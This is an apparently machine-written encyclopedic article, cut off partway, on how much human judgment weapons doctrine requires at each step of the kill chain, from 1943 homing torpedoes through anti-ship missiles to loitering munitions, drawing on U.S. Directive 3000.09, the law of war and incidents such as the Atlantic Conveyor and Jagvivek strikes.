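# Human judgment and machine autonomy in weapons doctrine, from homing torpedoes to AI agents

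## How a weapon reaches its target, and who decides at each step

An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and attack a target without further human action once someone has switched it on. Homing torpedoes, which steered towards the noise of a ship, already had some of this ability when they entered service in 1943. Guided missiles, automatic air defences and armed drones have since automated more of the steps between detecting a target and destroying it. Armed forces, governments and campaigners disagree about which of these steps a person must still carry out.

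In a modern force, the decision to fire consists of smaller decisions that different people may make hours or days apart. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the American services, describes these decisions in detail and separates deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners already know about, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during the current day's operations. Detailed planning for deliberate targeting generally starts 72 hours ahead, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, while a crew may have to finish dynamic targeting in minutes. Both kinds go through six steps, which airmen call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

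### One strike, in order

Suppose an enemy has hidden a truck-mounted missile launcher in farmland and a force wants to destroy it. The force has to find it first. Commanders decide what to look for and where, and then aircraft, satellites or soldiers on the ground search. Software can sort through the images and flag shapes that resemble a launcher. An analyst can decide which flagged shapes deserve a second look, or the software can pass them on by itself.

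The vehicle under the net may be a launcher, a decoy or a farmer's lorry, so the staff must next identify it. In this "fix" step, they keep sensors on it until they have what the manuals call positive identification, based on features such as its outline or radio emissions. They also establish a location precise enough to aim at and estimate how long the vehicle will stay exposed. A machine can compare the sensor data with a library of known vehicles. A person still judges whether the match is good enough, but may have done so months earlier by setting a threshold in the software.

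Tracking suits machines well because it consists of keeping sensors on the launcher and updating its position. If the sensors lose the launcher behind a wood, the staff may have to find it again and will probably have to identify it again, since the lorry that comes out on the far side may be a different one.

The next steps are selection, which means choosing this launcher as the thing to attack, and authorisation, which means permitting the attack. American doctrine combines them in the step named "target", but the argument about autonomy depends on the difference. The staff check that the launcher fits the commander's guidance and is not on a list of protected sites, and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how forces may fight) allow a strike. They also estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby and choose a suitable weapon. Computers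 can do much of the arithmetic and propose a pairing of weapon and target.

Who gives permission to attack depends on the mission and the target. On planned missions in the U.S. Air Force, the weapon's operator normally has the authority to engage once the joint force commander has approved the plan. For a target found during the flight, the crew may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. Some sensitive targets require approval from someone above the joint force commander.

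Software has lately moved furthest into the chain at the selection step. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the programs that merge sensor feeds and assign targets now matter more than the drone that carries the explosive. If such a program picks the launcher as the target and a missile only flies to it, the selection happened in a command post, and inspecting the missile would not reveal it. Part of this argument is a forecast. In the typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike that CSIS describes, a human commander still decides whether to engage.

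The next step is launch. Someone has to transmit the order, and the operator has to receive and understand it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the identity check to continue up to launch and through the engagement, in case the situation changes. With many weapons, though, no one can change the outcome after launch.

After launch, an operator may steer the weapon all the way, through a wire or by holding a laser spot on the target. The weapon may instead fly to map coordinates and strike whatever is there, or use its own sensor to home in on an object. Some weapons combine these methods. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, flew it for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. When the weapon hits, a fuze sets off the warhead, and nobody proposes that a person should time the detonation.

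Finally, the attacking force assesses the result. It uses sensors to check for damage and may attack again if it confirms a miss. Software can compare images from before and after the attack, but a second attack is a new use of force. A machine that judged the first attack a miss and then struck again would be returning to the selection step without new authorisation from anyone.

Real strikes are rarely this orderly. According to both American manuals, when one aircraft carries the sensor and the weapon, as an armed drone does, finding and identifying the target can happen almost simultaneously, and approval can take much less time. The U.S. Air Force warns that shortening the process adds risk, because it leaves less time to coordinate and to work out what a given weapon will do to a given target. In Ukraine, according to CSIS, a single small drone may have a crew of three to six people: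 a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and the commander. Automation could replace the pilot without changing who decides to attack, but replacing the commander would give that decision to a machine, even though it removes only one person from the crew.

### Seekers and lock-on

A homing weapon has a seeker, a sensor in its nose that lets it home in on an object. Electronics housed with the seeker turn its readings into steering commands. Some seekers detect the heat of an engine, some the sound of a propeller, and some a radar echo, while others compare a camera image with a stored one. A seeker has "locked on" when it is tracking one signal and the weapon is steering to follow it. Because the seeker follows a signal with certain measurable features, it may follow a decoy or a civilian vehicle that gives off a similar enough signal.

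With lock-on before launch, the seeker locks onto the target while the missile is still on its rail. The gunner can see what the missile is tracking and check that it is the right object before firing. The lock may still break or jump to something else.

In lock-on after launch, the weapon navigates towards the target's expected position, switches on its seeker and locks on to something it detects there. This allows a crew to fire from behind a hill or from beyond the seeker's range. The crew chooses the target, but the seeker picks out an object to match that choice after launch and out of their sight, so they cannot check the match before firing.

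How much this matters depends on the acquisition basket, which is the area in which the seeker can detect and lock on to something once it switches on. A ship making 30 knots covers five nautical miles during a ten-minute missile flight, and the firing crew cannot be sure of its direction. Unless someone sends the missile an update on the way, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 square kilometres. A basket large enough to cover that circle may also include a ferry. A smaller basket reduces that danger but makes the missile more likely to miss the ship.

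### The American definition and the "loop"

Most of the debate starts from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 (hereafter "the 2023 directive"). It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model.

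The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the weapon's technical sophistication. A crude weapon can therefore be autonomous and a very advanced one semi-autonomous. A missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous only if its users rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that the selected targets are the only ones in the area the seeker searches when it switches on. The same missile would not qualify if it were fired into a crowded strait without a particular ship selected.

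Journalists, academics and many officials instead describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has selected. With a person on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. With a person out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous categories. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, calls the match only rough, and several reasons support that view.

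The 2023 directive does not use the word "loop", and its categories are not three ascending levels of autonomy. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, is one kind of autonomous weapon system. Under the American definition, a weapon with an operator "on the loop" is already autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input, although the phrase suggests an intermediate category.

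Fire-and-forget munitions guide themselves after launch without further human input. The Congressional Research Service classifies them as "in the loop" because a person chose the target. Yet that person may be unable to intervene after launch, while the supervisor "on the loop" of an air-defence gun can still halt the firing. Anyone who takes "in the loop" to mean that a person keeps control until the last second will therefore misjudge both weapons.

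How a force uses a weapon can also differ from what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But according to the company's chief executive in 2023, the operator makes the final choice to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. The Altius also arguably meets both American definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected.

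Even when a person has clearly chosen a target, the choice can become outdated before the weapon arrives. A hypothetical example in Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a single tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected. Neither vocabulary has a term for how long a selection lasts.

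### Doctrine, policy and law

Rules about the human role in a strike come from doctrine, policy and law, which carry different weight. Doctrine is the guidance from which forces learn to fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call theirs authoritative and expect commanders to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Policy is what a ministry permits its own people to do. The 2023 directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", is policy. Law binds the state regardless of what its ministry wants to permit.

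A no-strike list records the places and objects that a force has put off limits, whether for legal or policy reasons. A hospital is listed because the law protects it, while another building may be listed because an ally asked for it. NATO (2016) published its targeting doctrine with a reservation stating that an attack on a listed entity does not always break the law.

Policy is also the easier of the two to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available.

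A president cannot rewrite the law of war in the same way, and three of its duties matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, not civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker should expect to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

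These duties fall on people and states, and they bear on different steps of the strike. Distinction depends heavily on identification. Proportionality requires someone to weigh harm against advantage, normally at authorisation, and the answer can change if a bus stops beside the launcher. The duty to call off an attack matters most when someone can still see the target and send commands to the weapon. If a missile locks on after launch and accepts no further commands, the crew must make its checks beforehand and allow for whatever may move into the seeker's search area during the flight.

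The law also applies before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges each member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". One ground for prohibition, in Article 51(4), is that users cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects. The legality of a homing weapon therefore depends partly on how well its seeker performs. A weapon that passes the review can still be used unlawfully. For example, a missile that is lawful to fire on the open sea may be unlawful to fire into a busy harbour.

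The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) that Article 36 does not specify how to carry out the review, which leaves the method largely up to each state. The ICRC holds that all states have an interest in such reviews, whether or not they have joined the Protocol. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) goes further and treats the article as a written form of an older customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. The United States signed but never ratified the Protocol, yet its Department of Defense orders legal reviews for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

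None of these duties specifies the step at which a person must act, and armed forces and governments have handled this in different ways. Under one arrangement, a person picks the target and the weapon only has to reach it. Under another, the person sets the area, the time and the type of target, and the weapon searches within those limits. Crews who defend ships and bases against incoming missiles often have no time for either, so they supervise a system that fires by itself and stop it if it goes wrong. Campaigners and many states ask for meaningful human control, which means that a person must have real control over each use of force, whichever of these arrangements the weapon was built for.

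## The person picks the target: homing torpedoes, cruise missiles and fire-and-forget weapons

In the oldest arrangement, a person chooses the target and the weapon steers itself after launch. A crew finds a ship, decides to attack it and fires a homing torpedo or missile. The argument for allowing this is that someone with authority decided to use force before launch, and the guidance only carries out that decision. The crew can't recall the weapon, but a gunner can't recall a shell either. A weapon that can follow a moving target should also hit it more often, and hit the things around it less often, than one that can't.

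The comparison with a shell fails when the weapon misses, because a stray shell usually lands near where the gunner aimed, while a homing weapon that loses its target may find another and pursue it just as accurately. From 1943 onwards, designers and crews dealt with this danger mostly by limiting where and when the weapon began to home, because early seekers could not tell a friendly ship from an enemy one.

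### Torpedoes that followed sound

In late 1941 the US Navy asked for a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop on a submerged submarine. The result was the Mark 24, nicknamed Fido. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes how the torpedo worked. Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound from the far side, so a propeller to the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand hydrophone. A circuit subtracted the signal on one side from the signal on the other and turned the rudder towards the louder side, by an angle proportional to the difference. A second circuit did the same for up and down.

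The torpedo ran in a preset circle at a fixed depth until its hydrophones picked up a strong enough noise. It would then follow any propeller, German or British. To protect surface ships, the designers made the depth control override the hydrophones and bring the torpedo back down if it rose above about 40 feet. This limit served as a rough way to identify U-boats, since a loud propeller below that depth in the wartime Atlantic probably belonged to one, but it would not have protected an Allied submarine at the same depth.

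Aircrews also protected surface ships by not dropping homing torpedoes when working with ships that were hunting submarines. Even so, one torpedo chased HMS Biter, a British aircraft carrier. The Naval Submarine League credits the Mark 24 with sinking 37 submarines, the first on 14 May 1943. The Mark 27, a later version launched from submarines, had a depth floor instead of a ceiling so that it would not dive back to the submarine that fired it.

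The German G7es, which the Allies called the GNAT, was a torpedo for U-boats to use against convoy escorts. It had two hydrophones side by side, and according to Uboataces, a website on U-boat history, they responded only to ships moving at between 12 and 19 knots. The worst danger was that the torpedo would home on the propellers of the U-boat that fired it. WW2DB, an online history of the war, reports that the torpedo ran straight for its first 400 metres before the acoustic system took over. Crews also had standing orders to dive to 60 metres after firing and stop the engines. The U-boat's safety therefore depended on both the torpedo's mechanism and the crew's actions. Even so, some historians suspect that U-972 was sunk by her own torpedo.

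### Radar seekers: Bat, Exocet and Harpoon

The US Navy's Bat was a glide bomb with a radar in its nose. The radar sent out pulses, and an autopilot linked to it moved the control surfaces on the wings to steer the bomb towards the reflected pulses. Bombers released it from 15,000 to 25,000 feet, according to Smithsonian magazine. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *23 Apr 1945* records its first use in combat, against Japanese shipping in the harbour at Balikpapan, Borneo. Parsch's *Bureau of Standards SWOD MK 9/ASM-N-2 Bat* (2003) calls it the world's first operational guided missile that needed no operator input after launch. The Bat worked poorly in harbours because the radar could only follow an echo, and near land it homed on docks and other unwanted objects instead of the ship the aircrew had chosen.

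Later anti-ship missiles had to deal with the same weakness. The American Harpoon, in service since 1977, was built to sink warships in the open ocean, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *AGM-84 Harpoon*. The Harpoon and the French Exocet both lock on after launch. They fly most of the way with their radar off, guided by instruments that measure their own movement.

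*Harpoon Employment in Naval Antisurface Warfare (ASUW)* (Grosick, Massey and Petersen, 1988) describes an attack of this kind from the Falklands War. On 4 May 1982, two Argentine pilots climbed to 500 feet and saw two contacts on their radar, one medium-sized and one large. They entered the contacts' ranges and directions into their Exocet missiles and fired one at each contact from 23 miles away. The missiles' homing radars came on about six miles out. Both missiles headed for the same ship, the British destroyer Sheffield. One missed, and the other started the fire that led to the ship's loss.

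A crew can adjust how much it leaves the seeker to decide. On the Harpoon, it can set the distance at which the radar switches on. According to the directory entry *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, a late switch-on requires a more exact target position but makes the radar harder for the enemy to fool. The crew can also fire knowing only the direction of the target. The radar then searches from the start, across a sector reaching 45 degrees to either side of the flight path. If the original Harpoon finds nothing, it destroys itself, whereas a later version flies a cloverleaf pattern and keeps looking until its fuel runs out. With the same family of missile, a crew can therefore choose a target precisely or fire knowing little more than that an enemy ship lies somewhere to the north.

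### Cruise missiles against fixed targets

On land, a planner can avoid most of this by choosing a place as the target. The Tomahawk land-attack missile carries a 450-kilogram warhead more than 1,300 kilometres, and *Optimizing Tomahawk Strikes* (2005) lists four ways it can find its position. It can measure its own movement, use satellite navigation, compare the height profile of the ground beneath it with a stored map (terrain contour matching), or compare camera images of the ground with stored ones (scene matching).

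All these methods establish the missile's position, but not what is at the target. The planner has selected one building at one set of coordinates, and a missile with no seeker for buildings cannot switch to the one next door. This is the strictest form of the arrangement in which a person picks the target. Its weakness is that the building's use can change before the missile arrives. At the speed of an airliner, a flight of 1,300 kilometres takes about an hour and a half, and the information behind the choice may already be days old at launch. If a command post has moved out and families have moved in, the missile will still fly to the same coordinates.

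Image matching can also guide the last part of the flight. The SLAM-ER, a land-attack missile developed from the Harpoon, compares the view from its infrared camera with reference images to find a pre-planned aimpoint. With an upgrade that reached the US fleet in 2002, a crew can fire it in the general direction of the target and let it find the match without help, though an operator can take over at any time. The missile picks an object out of a scene using a picture of that object that someone loaded beforehand.

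### What counts as a selected target

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive classifies weapons that follow this practice as semi-autonomous. Their software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The directive does not cover munitions that a person guides by hand the whole way, through a wire or with a laser.

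Homing missiles fit this category awkwardly, because a seeker that switches on after launch picks out a target itself. The clause that covers them and other fire-and-forget munitions relies on procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker's acquisition basket holds only targets a person has selected. In an attack on a ship, these procedures might include getting a fresh report of the target's position, checking the area for other vessels, firing from closer in and setting the radar to switch on late.

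People do all of these things, and the clause does not require the seeker itself to tell one object from another. A missile that can distinguish a frigate from a ferry falls into the same category as one that flies at the largest echo, provided that both rely on suitable procedures. The clause also does not specify how high the probability must be, and a crew might do everything possible to raise it and still have poor odds.

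This approach can reasonably be defended, because a force can train its crews in procedures and check that they follow them, and good procedures reduce the danger from any seeker, including a bad one. The directive also deals with the seeker elsewhere, by requiring realistic testing of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Both kinds must also complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break it off or seek more input from an operator. Poor target discrimination could therefore stop a weapon from entering service, but it would not change the weapon's category. The category matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review that most autonomous ones must pass.

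The directive is stricter about what an operator can select, since a model of tank does not count as a specific target group. Without that exclusion, there would be no real distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An officer could "select" every T-72 tank in a country, and a drone that hunted them for a week would still count as semi-autonomous. The officer would have decided to attack tanks that nobody had yet seen, in places nobody knew anything about. A T-72 in enemy hands is normally a lawful target wherever it is, so choosing by type may satisfy the rule of distinction. Proportionality is harder to satisfy, because it depends on what is near each tank at the time of the attack. An officer who selects a particular formation knows at least roughly where it is and can ask what is nearby.

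The same software can therefore belong in either category. If the reference image in a missile like the SLAM-ER shows one particular bridge, a person has selected the target. But the missile selects the target if an engineer replaces that image with images of a T-72 tank from every angle and the missile searches a valley for a match. The matching works in much the same way in both cases, but what the person knew and decided before launch is different.

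### How quickly a choice goes out of date

The clause on fire-and-forget munitions concerns the moment when the seeker switches on, which may be long after the crew chose the target. A simple calculation with entirely invented figures gives an idea of how much the delay matters.

Suppose a crew knows exactly where an enemy ship is when it fires. The ship can move at v = 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, in any direction. After a time t it may be anywhere in a circle of radius vt, and a seeker that is to be sure of finding it must search the whole circle. CIMSEC (2024), the Center for International Maritime Security, calls such a circle the area of uncertainty. Suppose also that other ships are scattered at random across the sea with a density of ρ = 0.005 per square kilometre, or one for every 200 square kilometres. The circle has an area of π(vt)², so on average it holds ρπ(vt)² other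 ships. For ships scattered independently, the chance that it holds at least one is

1 − exp(−ρπ(vt)²).

| Invented case | Age of the position | Radius of the circle | Other ships expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km flight at 290 m/s, no update | 345 seconds | 5.2 km | 0.42 | 34% |
| Same flight, update 30 seconds before the seeker switches on | 30 seconds | 0.45 km | 0.003 | 0.3% |
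| 450 km flight at 245 m/s, no update | 1,837 seconds | 27.6 km | 12 | Almost 100% |

The number of other ships in the circle grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples it. With these figures, the chance of finding at least one passes 10 per cent in just under three minutes. A faster missile lowers the chance by shortening the delay. At 1,000 metres per second, the 100-kilometre flight would bring it down to about 3.5 per cent. The slow, long flight in the last row is plausible. The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk could take 30 minutes to arrive, CIMSEC notes, and in that time a fast warship could steam 15 miles.

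The crew in the last row picked out a ship as deliberately as the crew in the first. But by the time the seeker switches on, it may detect a dozen other vessels, and the crew's decision then has little effect on which ship the missile hits. This happens because of the time that has passed, even though nobody has changed the decision and the missile has not malfunctioned.

The model leaves out several factors. A seeker that can tell ships apart may still pick the right one when others are inside the circle. Merchant ships bunch together in shipping lanes, so the true danger is lower than the formula's estimate in empty ocean and higher near a port. The seeker can search a smaller area if the crew knows the target's course, but it has to search a larger one if the first position is poor. In a scenario in the U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985), a drone looking for a ship over the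 horizon starts with a search radius of 100 miles, to which the planner adds the target's speed multiplied by the age of the report.

The middle row shows the value of a radio link. An upgraded Harpoon that joined the US fleet in 2017 has a two-way link that lets a crew correct the target's position during the flight or call off the attack. The link is useful only if it survives jamming and if some aircraft, ship or satellite can still see the target. Many crews fire from beyond the horizon, where they cannot see the target themselves.

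### Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, three weeks after the attack on the Sheffield, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocets at the British carrier group off the Falkland Islands. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and munitions for the landing force, and twelve people died. The defence minister Peter Blaker later told Parliament in a written answer that the missiles had "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983).

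Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, reconstructs the attack in more detail. Brooks, who had served as an officer on the ship, drew on the board of inquiry's report, ships' logs and letters from witnesses. In his reconstruction, the pilots saw two large vessels on their radar behind a smaller one and selected the largest of the three, probably the carrier Hermes. The missiles covered about ten miles a minute. The frigate Ambuscade had fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, in their path. Brooks thinks the seekers probably locked on to the chaff, lost it as they flew through, and searched again.

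Two large ships then lay ahead, Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor. Hermes had turned her bow towards the missiles, which made her a smaller radar target, and was trailing chaff of her own. The Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff launchers. She was meant to turn her stern to the missiles, but an order from Hermes put her on a course of 040 degrees, which exposed her side. Brooks suspects the message was garbled. She was heading 170 degrees, and a turn *of* 40 degrees to port, rather than *to* 040, would have pointed her stern at the missiles.

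If he is right, the pilots' choice of target held for less than about three minutes. The delay did little to divert the missiles, since Hermes could not have gone far in that time. They went to another ship because the defenders had set out to break the lock and a merchant vessel about a mile from the target offered a larger echo. The formula for scattered ships greatly understates the danger in a fleet, where ships sail close together and the enemy is trying to confuse the seeker. Nyland (1979) had already modelled such attacks for the RAND Corporation in *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, and found that confusion over the identity of ships limited the missiles more than the fleet's defences did.

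Other accounts differ on what the pilots had selected. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry for *MOD sitrep from HMS Hermes*, a report sent that evening, records two Exocets fired at Hermes. According to a British account that Grosick and colleagues cite, the target was the other carrier, Invincible, and chaff and electronic countermeasures diverted the missiles, which the French and the Argentines denied. Grosick and colleagues themselves write that the pilots fired at one large contact, believing it was a carrier. If so, that contact may have been the Atlantic Conveyor all along, and the missiles would have hit the target the pilots selected. The mistake would then have been human.

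The 2023 directive, written four decades later, would not settle the matter either. If the pilots selected Hermes, the missiles hit a ship the pilots had not selected. But Blaker told Parliament that the missiles "were fired at the carrier battle group", which the Atlantic Conveyor was sailing with, and a particular flotilla can be a specific target group under the directive. The wider the group a person may select, the fewer hits will count as mistakes. The Atlantic Conveyor's cargo probably made her a lawful target in any case, so the law of war would not have prohibited a strike that the directive's definition allowed.

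### Jagvivek, 1988

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at an old hulk on a missile range off Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed one of her crew. The Navy said in a statement that the missile had been "fired close enough to the path of the merchant vessel" for its seeker to home in on the ship, as reported in Deseret News' *Navy Missile Accidentally Hits Indian Merchant Ship, Killing 1* (1988).

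This is close to a pure case of the danger in the calculation, because the pilot had a definite target and nobody was using chaff or jamming. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the aircraft fired from beyond visual range of both the hulk and the freighter. The Navy had closed the area to shipping, issued a notice four days earlier and broadcast warnings by radio. A spokesman said that surveying the area thoroughly before firing was standard practice, and that he would find it "difficult to believe" that nobody had done so that day. The freighter's captain said the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the missile struck. Both men spoke within two days of the accident, before the Navy had finished its inquiry, so the blame is uncertain. On either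 account, the procedures failed to keep another ship out of the acquisition basket.

The directive calls such an event an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Its goal is for the services to reduce the probability of these events to an acceptable level. A single one would not make the Harpoon an autonomous weapon, however, because the test in the clause on fire-and-forget munitions is whether the weapon relies on procedures to keep other objects out of the basket. The Navy had such procedures when the Jagvivek sailed into the range.

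## The person sets the area, the time and the type of target: search weapons and loitering munitions

A force often knows what it wants to destroy but not where the target is. Missile crews who drive out of hiding, fire and drive away may never stay in view long enough for anyone to target them. A commander can still decide that a weapon may attack any missile launcher it finds in a particular valley during the next half-hour. The weapon then searches the valley and selects a launcher. Supporters of this approach say the commander exercises the necessary judgment before launch, by setting the area, the time and the type of target.

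Under the American definition these weapons are autonomous, because no operator selects the individual target. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, divides them by how they search. "Static search weapons" stay in one place and wait, while "bounded search weapons" move around inside an assigned area, often called a kill box. In American designs of both kinds, software compares what the sensor detects with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacks only what matches.

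### Two Cold War weapons at sea

The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo") mine in 1979 to sink Soviet submarines. An aircraft or a submarine laid the mine in deep water, where an anchor held it to the sea floor. Its sonar could tell a submarine from a ship by sound, according to VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*. When an enemy submarine came close, the mine released a torpedo that followed the noise to the hull. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, gives the mine's published range as 8,000 yards. One mine could therefore cover about 168 square kilometres, whereas a ship has to pass over an ordinary mine to set it off.

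Work nevertheless rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low. There were no civilian objects underwater for the mine to hit, the sonar ignored surface ships, and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were and kept away. The limit on time was looser, since mines can stay active for years unless built to switch themselves off. CAPTOR would not officially count as an autonomous weapon, because the 2012 edition of the American directive excluded mines.

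The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile reached American surface ships in 1982 and submarines a year later. During the missile's flight, a target ship might leave the area where the missile's seeker could detect it, so the designers made the missile search for it. The crew fired towards a ship that a helicopter or patrol aircraft had reported. Some distance short of the expected position, the missile began to weave from side to side. It scanned for the enemy's radar emissions and used its own radar to lock on to a target, according to the directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The search pattern had to cover everywhere the ship could have gone at full speed since launch, which used a lot of fuel. Naval Gazing (2020), a blog on naval history, puts the missile's effective range at about 250 nautical miles, although it could fly 450.

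Naval Gazing also reports a simulation from the 1980s in which 139 missiles were fired. Of these, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. If the crew had chosen one particular ship, 61 of the 78 hits were mistakes, but if they had authorised an attack on any enemy ship in the area, only the eight hits on neutral ships were.

Even the smaller number put officers off. Bryan McGrath, who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He could not be confident about what would be in the search area when the missile arrived, and the missile could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel. That risk might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in a lesser conflict a crew was unlikely to get approval to fire. McGrath also disliked using an expensive missile on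 a search that might find nothing. The U.S. Naval Institute similarly says the missile was short-lived because the fleet of the time could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The Navy retired it in 1994 without having used it in combat. McGrath said he would want a data link in a future weapon more than autonomy.

### Why the size of the box matters

After the 1991 Gulf War the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search a kill box of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its target library. The tests went well, but Work writes that Pentagon leaders refused to field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. A data link would have let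 an operator check each target, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to jam.

Enlarging the search area can make a weapon's matches less reliable, as some invented figures show. Suppose a seeker recognises 90 per cent of launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of similarly shaped lorries for launchers. In an area with three launchers and 30 lorries, it will match an average of 2.7 launchers and 0.3 lorries, so one match in ten is false. If the area is enlarged to include 300 lorries but still only three launchers, the average number of false matches rises to three, and more than half of all matches are lorries, even though the seeker's error rates have not changed.

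The result is worse if the launchers have already driven away, because every match is then a lorry. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent, in the small box and 95 per cent in the large one. A commander who draws the box therefore also determines how often the weapon will be wrong, and needs a fair idea of what else is inside to draw it sensibly.

### Harpy and Harop

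Radars are easier to find than lorries because they transmit. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has exploited this since the early 1990s with the Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals and dives onto their source. *HARPY* (2025), IAI's sales brochure, describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. IAI also advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is.

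Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compare the Harpy with the American HARM missile, which also attacks radars. HARM covers its 90-kilometre range in about four and a half minutes, so a crew would waste it by firing without a known radar to aim at. The Harpy flies at no more than 185 kilometres an hour and can cover 500 kilometres, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air. Its seeker need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but the extra time changes the crew's decision. A HARM crew decides to destroy a radar it knows about, while a Harpy crew decides to destroy whatever enemy radars turn up in an area. *Army of None* lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the Harpy's buyers.

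A radar's signal can reveal what kind of radar it is, but not what is near it. An air-defence radar parked next to a block of flats transmits the same signal as one in an empty field. A commander who launches a Harpy therefore has to judge in advance whether an attack would be proportionate everywhere in the area where such a radar might be.

The Harop, a later IAI munition, has a camera and an operator. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists a flight time of nine hours and a much wider range of targets, including tanks, command posts, supply depots and uncrewed boats. Many of these are harder to recognise than a radar. A supply depot, for example, may look like any other warehouse. The operator sits in a control shelter and can order or abort an attack in real time, which IAI presents as a way to avoid collateral damage.

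IAI's brochure leaves the operator's role unclear. It advertises a "man-in-the-loop attack", which suggests that the operator approves each target, and *Army of None* describes a mode in which the operator chooses the target directly. But the brochure also calls the Harop "supervised" and says that someone "may" abort it. An operator who can only abort is supervising an autonomous weapon. Jamming the operator's radio link could remove even that power, and the immunity to jamming that IAI advertises covers only satellite navigation, which uses a different signal. If the link fails, the Harop will either carry on or break off, and someone must have decided which before launch.

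### Brimstone and the laser

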